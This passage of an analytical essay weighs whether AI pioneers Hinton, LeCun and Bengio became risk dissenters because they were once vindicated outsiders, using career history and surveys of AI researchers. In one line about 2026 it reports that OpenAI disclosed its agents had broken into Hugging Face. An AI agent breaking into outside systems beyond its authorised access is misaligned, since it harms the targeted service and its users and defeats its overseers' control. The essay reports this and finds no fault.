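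Other disciplines were more welcoming. Hinton went from Edinburgh to the University of California, San Diego, and then to applied psychology at Cambridge. In 1982, four years before neural networks came back into fashion, he became a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. The university was a center of the rival approach, symbolic AI, and two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, worked there.

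### The boom of the late 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train a network's middle layers, which answered the question left open in 1969. Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions of the method from 1970 and 1974, and one that LeCun published in 1985. But the 1986 version was the one that caught on, and within two years neural networks were fashionable.

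Olazaran gives figures for how quickly this happened. A neural network meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and the next year's had 160. The first big international conference, in San Diego in 1987, drew 1,500 people, and the next one drew 2,200. New journals appeared, and DARPA approved a 28-month programme worth $33 million, though its own study had led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. At the 1986 meeting nobody recognised Widrow, and he had to raise his hand and introduce himself when a speaker mentioned his work from 1963. Two years later Minsky had to defend himself, and he began his talk by remarking that everybody seemed to think he was the devil.

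The number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, according to Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere's count from 2,740 abstracts. Olazaran also quotes their growth rate of 60%, presumably per year. At that rate a sixfold increase takes nearly four years, so although the boom clearly happened, its exact dates are doubtful.

LeCun and Bengio therefore began their careers in very different conditions from Hinton's. LeCun came just before the boom. He told Rothman that he read a 1983 paper by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski at the start of his graduate studies and thought they were the only people in the world who understood the need for learning algorithms. He finished his doctorate in 1987, as the big conferences began. Bengio started in the mid-1980s, and for his master's thesis he trained a neural network to recognise spoken syllables. Hinton, who later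 became his ally, was an external reviewer and, as Bengio remembers it, wrote something like "This should not work."

Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990 and found that three-quarters had entered the field since 1984. Bengio was one of these newcomers. Few colleagues at his university cared about the subject, but it takes less independence to join a growing field than a dead one. If selection made the laureates an unusual group, it probably affected Bengio later, when he stayed in the field and many of the other newcomers left.

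### Support vector machines and the second decline

In the 1990s the support vector machine emerged as a new rival to neural networks within machine learning itself, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It worked very well on the small datasets researchers had at the time, and it had a mathematical property that neural networks lacked.

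This property is convexity. Let *L* be the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, and let *u* and *v* be any two settings of the program's adjustable numbers. *L* is convex if

*L*(*λu* + (1 − *λ*)*v*) ≤ *λL*(*u*) + (1 − *λ*)*L*(*v*)

for every *λ* between 0 and 1. In other words, the surface is shaped like a bowl, and a program that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest point. A neural network offers no such guarantee. If you exchange two of its middle units, along with all their connections, it computes exactly the same thing with a different setting. But a setting halfway between the two usually does something worse, so there is a hill between two equally good valleys. Other valleys may be less good, and training can get stuck in one of them.

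Many reviewers thought this settled the question. A French deep learning pioneer told Cardon and colleagues that supporters of the new method responded to every neural network paper by pointing out that it wasn't convex. LeCun called this an epidemic of "convexitis". He argued that if a method works in practice without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is the wrong one for the job. He was right about large networks, but he had much less evidence in the 1990s than he has now.

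Cardon and colleagues describe the years from 1995 to 2007 as a second winter, when institutions rarely supported neural networks and conferences refused papers on them. Yet in their own citation analysis, neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the same period. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science, a database of scientific research, and found 106,278 publications using neural network terms and 65,522 using symbolic AI terms. They charted the ratio of citations between the two sets from 1935 to 2005. By this measure, neural networks led in the early years of computing, symbolic AI led from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks clearly led again from the mid-1990s.

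Part of the discrepancy may come from using a ratio, which rises when its denominator shrinks. If citations of symbolic work fell from 100 to 40 while citations of neural network papers stayed at 60, the ratio would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 even though interest in neural networks hadn't grown. Something like this could have happened, because the market for commercial symbolic AI had collapsed in the late 1980s.

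Later citations could also inflate the figures for earlier years. The chart begins decades before anyone used the phrase "deep learning", which was one of the search terms, so it probably dates each citation by when the cited work appeared. In that case, a 1997 paper that almost everyone ignored until 2015 would raise the measured influence of neural networks in 1997.

But the main reason is probably that symbolic AI was no longer the competition. Support vector machines belong to neither collection, so the chart can't show neural networks losing to them. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the machine learning community lost interest in neural networks in about 1995, but that electrical engineers carried on after computer scientists had given up. Rappa and Debackere's 1990 survey of neural network researchers fits this, since 34% of respondents came from electrical engineering and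 only 18% from computer science. Engineers could publish on neural networks throughout the supposed winter, but the subject was out of favour in machine learning and computer vision, where the laureates most wanted recognition.

### Reasonable doubts

LeCun himself attributes the loss of interest to technical difficulty rather than prejudice. He told Fridman that researchers had to write everything from scratch in languages such as Fortran or C. They often set the starting connection strengths badly or made the network too small, because textbooks warned against having too many adjustable numbers. Then they tried it on exclusive-or because they lacked other data, saw it succeed about half the time, and gave up. A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed similarly recalled that only five laboratories in the world could train the networks.

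LeCun's group was one of them, but it couldn't share its tools. The group had written its own programming system at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and LeCun says the company's lawyers would never have let them give it away. AT&T also held two patents on convolutional networks, the design for recognising images that LeCun had developed there. When the company split up in 1996, it gave the patents to NCR, a maker of cash machines, where according to LeCun nobody knew what a convolutional network was. When he returned to the subject in about 2002, he hoped NCR wouldn't notice before the patents expired in 2007.

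A computer scientist who had tried and failed to make neural networks work had a fair reason to doubt them, especially if the people who claimed success couldn't release their code. A vindicated researcher who knows this history could conclude that the field was slow without thinking it foolish, and would then have less reason to distrust its next consensus.

### How many papers the field really refused

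Journals published neural network papers during what Cardon and colleagues call the winter, so Hinton's claim that journals refused them is wrong as a general statement. In 1998 the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, a leading engineering journal, published a long article on convolutional networks by LeCun, Bengio and two colleagues. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published Bengio's neural language model, a distant ancestor of today's chatbots, in 2003. *Science* published Hinton's work on training deep networks in 2006.

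The case for exclusion is stronger for conferences, which matter more than journals in much of computer science. The vision researcher in Cardon and colleagues' article says you couldn't publish a neural network paper until about 2010. He remembers that nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun, then a guest professor at his laboratory, and that the main vision conference kept refusing LeCun's papers. His memory isn't exact, though. He gets the error rates in the 2012 ImageNet contest slightly wrong, and he remembers Alex Krizhevsky, by then a doctoral student, as looking about 17. Cardon and colleagues rely on only three interviews of this kind, all with people who took part in the revival of neural networks and had reason to remember the opposition well.

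LeCun's protest of 2012 is better evidence because he made it before the ImageNet result. Early that year the same vision conference rejected a paper in which he and his colleagues used a neural network to label every part of a scene. He wrote to the organisers that he would stop sending papers to vision conferences. He said that the paper beat published results on standard tests, and that the reviewers had faulted the network for learning its own features instead of using ones that people had designed. He was not a neutral judge of his own paper, but a major machine learning conference accepted it the same year, which suggests that the work was sound and that machine learning researchers had become more receptive to neural networks than computer vision researchers.

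Rejections alone don't prove bias, because large computer science conferences turn down about three papers in four. Even if reviewers ignored the method, an author would have a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of four rejections in a row. To show bias, one would have to compare the acceptance rates of neural network papers and other papers of similar quality. Conferences seldom keep old reviews, so this may no longer be possible.

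Neural network researchers got their own conference in 1987, when engineers founded Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Denver. Olazaran says about 750 people came. It gradually became a general machine learning conference, where neural networks were one method among many and not a popular one. In 2007 the organisers turned the deep learning group down. According to Cardon and colleagues, its members held an unofficial meeting at a Vancouver hotel instead and drove participants there. The group was out of favour, but it still had allies and an audience.

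The field also had some money. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a research programme under Hinton that brought together the people still working on neural networks, including LeCun and Bengio. Cardon and colleagues call CIFAR their only source of support, which can't be literally true, because Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all had salaried posts and the programme began nine years into the decline. But it gave them regular meetings and colleagues who took the work seriously.

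Unlike most outcasts, LeCun also had a working product. AT&T's engineers used his convolutional networks to build a system for reading the amounts on cheques. Banks were using it in cash machines by 1994 and in large back-office machines by 1995, just as machine learning researchers were losing interest in neural networks. LeCun estimated that it eventually read between 10 and 20% of all cheques in the United States.

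Hinton received several honours during the same period. In 1998 the Royal Society elected him a fellow, and he became the first director of a charity-funded neuroscience unit at University College London. In 2001 he won the first Rumelhart Prize, a major award in cognitive science. With that record, he was not an outcast from science. It is more accurate to say, as Rothman does, that most researchers thought neural networks were mildly interesting at best and a waste of time at worst.

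### The three careers compared

The table shows how the three men spent the years before 2012. The first row counts the years each worked in the field while neural networks were out of fashion, starting with his graduate studies. The dates are approximate because there is no exact date when neural networks went out of fashion.

| | Hinton | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the minority | About 31 (1972–86 and 1995–2012) | About 20 (1983–86 and 1995–2012), including six on other work | About 18 (1985–86 and 1995–2012) |
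| Main jobs | Research posts in San Diego and Cambridge, then professor at Carnegie Mellon, Toronto and University College London | AT&T from 1988 to 2002, then New York University from 2003 | University of Montreal from 1993 |
| Main funding | University and public grants, a charitable foundation from 1998 to 2001, CIFAR from 2004 | AT&T until 2002, then university grants and CIFAR | Canadian public grants, with CIFAR from 2004 |
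| Time spent on other work | No long break | About 1996 to 2002, mainly on image compression | No long break, though he also worked on other machine learning methods |

Hinton was in the minority much longer than the other two, and he spent the first eleven years there without them. His isolation also helped him, because so few good universities worked on neural networks that, as Rothman points out, many of the most talented people came to him. He felt "dead in the water" at 46, when his wife died and left him to raise two small children. This was the lowest point of his career, and it had little to do with hostile reviewers.

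Hinton also thought of neural networks as a project that might succeed only in a hundred years, after his death. If he expected it to take that long, 2012 proved him right about the method but badly wrong about the speed. He had underestimated the speed of progress again by 2023, when he decided that dangerous AI was much closer than he had thought. The first surprise could have prepared him to take the second one seriously. That lesson would come from his own mistake, so it differs from learning to trust himself over his field.

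LeCun's exclusion was the most comfortable materially and perhaps the most irritating socially. He worked at one of the richest industrial laboratories in the world, and when anyone told him that neural networks were useless, he could point to the banks that used his. He did no machine learning for about six years, so he had few papers on it for the field to reject in that time, and the sharpest rejections came after he returned. The ImageNet result changed other people's minds at the 2012 meeting, but LeCun had little reason to change his, because he had known for at least eighteen years that his networks worked. The vision researcher in Cardon and colleagues' article recalls that someone at the meeting asked LeCun whether the winning network was really so different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and that he cheerfully answered that it was exactly the same.

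Bengio's documented exclusion was the shortest and mildest of the three. He became a professor at 29, while the boom was still going, and kept the same post through the decline. He says his loneliness had ended in the late 1980s, when he met LeCun and Hinton. If years of holding out alone make a scientist ready to warn about AI risk, Bengio should have been the least likely of the three laureates to do so.

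### Whether more exclusion goes with stronger dissent

If being excluded made the laureates readier to dissent, those who were excluded more should be readier to do so. Testing the alarm version of the hypothesis means ranking the three men by how excluded they were and by how alarmed they are about AI, then checking whether the two rankings match.

Hinton spent the most years in the minority, followed by LeCun and then Bengio. Leaving out the six years LeCun spent on other work reduces his total to about 14 and puts him behind Bengio. The ranking by alarm about AI is also uncertain. LeCun is clearly the least alarmed, but either of the others could be first, since Hinton puts a number on the danger and Bengio demands more of his colleagues. Pairing the two possible rankings by years with the two by alarm gives four comparisons. The rankings match exactly in only one of them, which leaves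 out LeCun's years on other work and treats Hinton as the most alarmed.

That match would mean very little. Three people can stand in six different orders, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. And anyone who tries several ways of counting gets several chances to find agreement. With *k* independent comparisons, the probability of at least one perfect match is

1 − (5/6)^*k*

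which is already 52% when *k* is four. The four comparisons above overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above one in six.

The alarm version looks weaker when the three are ranked by how harshly the field treated them. LeCun has the best-documented rejections and is the least alarmed, while Bengio has the fewest and is asking researchers to leave their jobs. LeCun's 2012 letter fits the independence version better, because it shows him openly defying a whole research community. But he wrote it before the ImageNet result, so being proved right by that result can't explain it. The letter fits his own explanation that he has always been outspoken, though a quarrel about neural networks is weak evidence of how he would behave in other disputes.

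The independence version could also rest on how many times each man saw the consensus on neural networks reverse. Hinton worked through the rejection of the 1970s, the boom, the second decline and the final success. Someone who has seen three reversals has good grounds for giving the next consensus little weight. LeCun and Bengio arrived around the time of the first reversal and saw the other two as established researchers. The three men differ much less on this measure than in years of exclusion, and all of them had reason to distrust a consensus about AI. But so did everyone else who worked in the field from the 1980s to 2012, including those who gave up on neural networks.

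A proper test therefore needs many more people. If years of exclusion and strength of dissent were correlated at 0.5, a study would need about 29 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85. Rappa and Debackere counted some 1,200 neural network researchers by 1988, so there were plenty of candidates. Someone would have to find out how long each of them stayed with neural networks after 1995, and what those still alive now say about the dangers of AI.

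## Who is dissenting from whom, and when the dissent began

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun count as dissenters only if most of some group disagrees with them. Surveys are the best guide to what most AI researchers think, because the few who give interviews are a poor sample. Hinton is much closer to the middle of his field on extinction than his reputation suggests, and LeCun is in the majority on the limits of current methods.

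### How worried AI researchers are

The most widely used figures on AI researchers' views of the risk date from October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778, or 15%, took part. Each respondent received one of three questions at random about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions named different causes.

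| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the median in the second row should be no higher than in the first, but it is twice as high. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the wording probably explains the difference, and the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

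All three means fall within Hinton's range of 10 to 20%. A minority gave very high figures, which pulled the means above the medians, but Hinton isn't far from the typical respondent either. Across these questions and a similar one, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, the bottom of his range. LeCun isn't alone either, since 42% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%.

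The independence version of the hypothesis predicts that vindicated outsiders differ among themselves more than other researchers do. Answers to the first question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Take Hinton's estimate as 15 and LeCun's as zero, and let *b* be the figure that Bengio declines to give. The variance of the three is then

[15² + 0² + *b*² − (15 + *b*)²/3] / 2

This exceeds 23² only if *b* is above about 45. So unless Bengio privately thinks the chance of catastrophe is at least close to 50%, the three laureates are no further apart than AI researchers usually are.

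Some researchers distrust the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that many of the questions were asked from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. If others like him refused, the results would overstate researchers' worry. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't be producing that figure.

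A harder problem is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may be more consistent, but a median of 5% could still reflect little more than a sense that the outcome is unlikely but possible.

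Answers to an open-ended question give a different impression. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Grace puts the response rate of what appears to be the same survey at 4%, so it may be less representative than her own survey.

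The two results are compatible. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity but name online lies as their first concern, because they think AI is almost certain to flood the internet with them. But the results suggest that Hinton and Bengio are more unusual in the priority they give to extinction than in how likely they think it is.

### LeCun's herd and Marcus's majority

In an article that DT Next reprinted, LeCun described a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley, where everyone has to work on the same thing. He thinks this leaves little room for approaches that may prove better. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on what he considers a dead end.

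Marcus replies that it is ludicrous to portray LeCun as isolated when most researchers share his doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence. Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research, together with a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would produce artificial general intelligence.

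The 76% may come from a small, self-selected group, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% of them, or about 147 people, chose the topic of AI with a physical body, for example. The question also covered all current approaches and asked only about scaling them, so a researcher who expected language models to reach general intelligence with one or two new ideas could have answered "unlikely" without agreeing with LeCun.

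Even so, LeCun and Marcus can both be right, because people can act as a herd even when most of them doubt the approach they are following. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that today's technology won't lead to true intelligence. But he adds that it is increasingly useful for lucrative work such as programming, and that LeCun's own methods are unproven. A company could employ many people who share his view and still spend nearly all its money on language models.

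Marcus also disputes LeCun's claim to have said this "from the beginning". He writes that when he criticised language models in 2019, LeCun accused him of fighting a "rearguard action", and that in November 2022 LeCun was still promoting Meta's language models as "amazing work". He says LeCun became a sharp critic only after ChatGPT overtook Meta. If so, LeCun's dissent over language models is about as recent as Hinton's and Bengio's over risk, and began for less flattering reasons. But Marcus has a stake in this, since he says he was probably the first to make the criticism. LeCun's praise also doesn't prove that he changed his mind, because he could have admired the models without thinking they would lead to human-level intelligence.

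A more recent poll suggests a narrower majority. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. About 52% said that general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. The drop from 76% may not be real, because the small sample gives the 52% a margin of error of nearly ten points either way and Cybernews worded its question differently from AAAI. Still, LeCun can no longer count on an overwhelming majority.

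Doubting current methods doesn't commit anyone to LeCun's relaxed timetable, though people often assume the two go together. In the same poll, two-thirds of respondents thought that general intelligence already existed or would arrive within five years, and more than half thought a breakthrough was still needed. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore have held both views.

### The heads of the companies change sides

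Hinton and Bengio differed from other AI researchers more on policy than on the probability of catastrophe. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Bengio had signed the call for a six-month pause that March, so nearly two-thirds of respondents preferred faster progress than he did.

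Researchers who study the harms AI already does also criticized the call. *Measuring the Machine* reports that virtually all the critics thought such letters neglected present problems, and some pointed out that several signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. Even then, these critics saw Hinton, Bengio and the executives as being on the same side.

By 2026 many more people in the industry had joined them. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* lists Amodei, OpenAI's head of research and the chief scientist at Meta AI among the signatories. LeCun had left Meta eight months earlier. Altman didn't sign, but he said in an interview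 published that day that developers might have to slow down so that society could catch up.

The statement is milder than some headlines about it. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", according to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

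The language became stronger in September. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the alarm then growing inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%. His estimate is more frightening than Hinton's, which usually has no deadline. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, Amodei published an essay on September 13 arguing that the pace of AI development must change, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. NDTV Profit reports that Hassabis also wants to pace development.

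Researchers at large may have moved the same way, though the comparison with 2023 is loose because the questions and samples differ. In the October 2026 poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which appears to cover the same poll, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 64% also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found it not at all plausible.

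Academics may now be calmer about AI than company researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Bengio is a professor who wants company researchers to leave their employers, but on that question he sounds more like them.

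The table shows where each laureate stood by late 2026.

| Compared with | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at large | Near the average on extinction risk | With about half on slowing down | Low on risk, but with the majority on scaling |
| Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Agrees on slowing down | Agrees on slowing down, but wants their safety researchers to resign | Disagrees about the danger and about language models |
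| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees that extinction is not a serious worry |
| The other two laureates | Agrees with Bengio | Agrees with Hinton | Disagrees with both |

Hinton is barely a dissenter any more. He disagrees publicly with Huang, who calls his warnings harmful, according to Geo News, but Huang sells chips and isn't one of Hinton's scientific peers. Hinton told NDTV that researchers are pushing back strongly against Huang, and he thinks politicians aren't because Huang has influence with President Trump. In his Nobel interview, Hinton said that leading researchers hardly disagree about whether machines will become more intelligent than people, only about when.

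LeCun now disagrees with more of the industry than he did in 2023, although his opinion of the danger hasn't changed. Hinton and Bengio have also kept broadly to the warnings they gave that year, and executives have moved toward their views. Bengio still dissents only in asking safety researchers to leave. A count of dissenters in 2026 would therefore miss Hinton and Bengio, whom a count in the spring of 2023 would have included. Any test of the hypothesis has to compare each person's view with the majority view at the time they first spoke.

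### Ten years of agreeing with the field

The ImageNet result came in the autumn of 2012. Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, and Hinton began his public warnings that May. If being proved right made them readier to warn about AI, the effect took more than ten years to appear.

Hinton and Bengio both thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, and neither says he was hiding his fears in the meantime. Hinton recalls in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* assuming that people could worry about such machines later. Bengio also expected them to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, but still thought existential risk would matter only in the distant future.

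Surveys from the time confirm that this was the ordinary view. The peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, compares three surveys on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. The date was almost the same in the summer of 2022, at 2060, but had moved up to 2047 by October 2023.

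Bengio's estimate moved further. His range for superhuman AI went from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. The geometric midpoint of that range fell from about 45 years to 10, while the field's estimate fell from 37 years to 24. He had expected superhuman AI slightly later than his colleagues did and came to expect it much sooner. The exact gap means little, because the field's estimate depends on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents gave 2116 as the date by which it was 50% likely.

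Although researchers now expected powerful AI sooner, their estimates of the danger hardly changed. The median answer to the first extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The surveys didn't follow the same people from year to year, and only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022. Still, the October 2023 results give no sign that Hinton's and Bengio's warnings that spring persuaded many colleagues.

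Hinton and Bengio saw the same language models as their colleagues but reacted more strongly. Most of those colleagues revised their timetables without becoming more afraid. This difference is the part of the timing that best fits the hypothesis, because Hinton and Bengio's experience of being right before could be part of the reason for it. It could just as well be that they had given the danger little thought until then, whereas the typical researcher had already allowed for it. LeCun had also been proved right, and he didn't react that way.

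The timing suggests that the technology prompted their dissent. If vindication had made each man likely to speak out at some point, with every year from 2013 to 2023 equally likely, the chance that both would begin in the same year would be 1/11, or about 9%. They are friends, so one could have prompted the other, but friendship doesn't explain why they began within months of ChatGPT's release.

### A taboo subject

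In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bengio called existential risk a taboo among AI researchers. The AAAI report supports him and suggests where the taboo came from. AI had been through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers promised too much. Other computer scientists looked down on the field, and before deep learning succeeded, many people who worked on machine learning avoided the words "artificial intelligence". They learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the chapter that gives this history, isn't a neutral witness, because his own warnings had run into the taboo.

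Many researchers gave worrying answers about AI on questionnaires before either Hinton or Bengio spoke out, though a taboo may have kept their views hidden. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. About 36% agreed that AI could plausibly lead to a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. In Grace's 2022 survey, which closed four months before ChatGPT came out, the median probability given for extinction was already 5%.

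Worried researchers may not have known how many others agreed with them. In Grace's 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A worried researcher could easily have expected colleagues to think him ignorant, even though around half of them gave extinction at least a 5% chance. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt a norm but assume everyone else accepts it.

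If that is what happened, Hinton and Bengio departed further from what their colleagues said publicly than from what those colleagues believed privately. Breaking a silence takes less confidence in one's own judgement than contradicting a real majority. It mainly requires having little to lose from ridicule, and either their years as outsiders or their Turing Award might have put them in that position. But the taboo was probably strongest before 2023, and neither man challenged it then.

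The silence seems to have lasted longer inside the companies. Coxon said when he resigned that many colleagues privately feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could do so.

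### Whether anyone can dissent before disagreeing

Defenders of the hypothesis have a good reply to the ten-year gap, which is that nobody can dissent before they disagree. In the rule *ax* − *by* > *c*, if the researcher sees almost no evidence of danger (*x*), no amount of self-confidence (*a*) will produce a warning. More generally,

chance of public dissent = chance of disagreeing × chance of speaking, given disagreement

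Suppose vindication doubled the chance that a pioneer who disagreed would say so publicly, from 30% to 60%. While the chance of disagreeing was only 2%, the chance of public dissent would have risen from 0.6% to 1.2%, which nobody would notice. Once the chance of disagreeing reached 60%, the same doubling would raise the chance of public dissent from 18% to 36%. A real effect could therefore go unnoticed for ten years and then suddenly become visible. Hinton was still willing to dissent during that decade, since he spent part of it defending capsule networks against nearly everyone.

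The reply works, but it means accepting that vindication didn't make Hinton and Bengio disagree with their field about AI risk. Vindication may only have made them quicker to voice their disagreement, which isn't enough to support the alarm version of the hypothesis.

Bengio's case also counts against the idea that 2012 taught the pioneers to distrust the consensus. The field had just been wrong about neural networks, which worked far sooner than most people expected. Anyone who learned from that would naturally have asked whether the field was also wrong to think human-level AI so distant. Yet Bengio stayed with the majority even after reading Russell's book. In his defence, the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that the majority view looked right, and he could reach it without deferring to anyone.

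A fairer test of the hypothesis would measure the delay between becoming worried and saying so in public, not the ten years. Bengio's delay can't have been more than about sixteen weeks, the time from ChatGPT's release to the pause letter, and his concern was still growing when he signed. Someone who shared the fears of that 36% in 2022 and has never mentioned them in public has already waited four years. If vindicated outsiders consistently have shorter delays than equally eminent colleagues with the same worries, their past probably did help them to speak. Here too, the dates would have to come from records made at the time.

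## Whether the pattern holds among other researchers

Like Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto spent years on an approach their field dismissed and then saw it succeed. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. They also disagree with each other about existential risk, as the other three do. Adding them and eight other well-known researchers makes thirteen cases, which is still a tiny sample but enough to check whether outsiders who succeeded warn about AI more often than people who were never outsiders.

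### How to sort the researchers

Anyone who picks the examples first can make them support almost any conclusion, so the rules have to come before the names. Four questions apply to each person:

1. Did most of the field reject or ignore the person's main approach for at least ten years?
2. Did a later public success prove the approach right?
3. Does the person warn that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, or dismiss such warnings?
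4. Does a close peer publicly take the other side? A close peer is someone who shared a major prize with the person or co-wrote their best-known work.

For the third question, this report counts a person's most recent words and their signing of a statement about extinction or loss of control. The clearest example is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

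Signing doesn't commit anyone to a high probability, since someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably agree with the sentence. Not signing is even weaker evidence, because people leave statements unsigned for many reasons. The Decoder noted that LeCun's name was missing, but he counts as dismissing the danger because of what he has said.

### Sutton and Barto

In the late 1970s most researchers who modelled neurons treated them as logic gates, but Barto's group at the University of Massachusetts was exploring the idea that each neuron is a hedonist, seeking as much pleasure and as little pain as it can. Barto calls this "kind of a crazy idea" in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton joined about a year after the project began and became Barto's first doctoral student.

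In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the machine which action was correct. It receives only a reward or a penalty, often long after the action that earned it. Sutton's doctoral work dealt with this delay. Let *V*(*s*) be the machine's estimate of the total reward it can expect from situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it adjusts the old estimate:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

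Here *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 60% chance of winning, makes a move, and then lowers its estimate to 30%. With *γ* at 1 and no reward yet, the term in brackets is −0.3. The program can learn from the blunder immediately instead of waiting until it loses the game.

Barto told the Associated Press' *AI pioneers win top prize* that early on they were "kind of in the wilderness". Their position was fairly comfortable at first, because the Air Force paid for the project and the senior researchers left the two men alone for five years. In Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), Barto recalls later periods when he couldn't get funding because he refused to switch to a fashionable topic.

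Their public success came in 2016 and 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program used reinforcement learning to beat the world's best Go players. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training language models. Sutton had evidence much earlier, because Gerald Tesauro had used Sutton's method to build a backgammon program that could beat the best human players. LeCun also had early evidence, since his networks were reading cheques long before the ImageNet contest.

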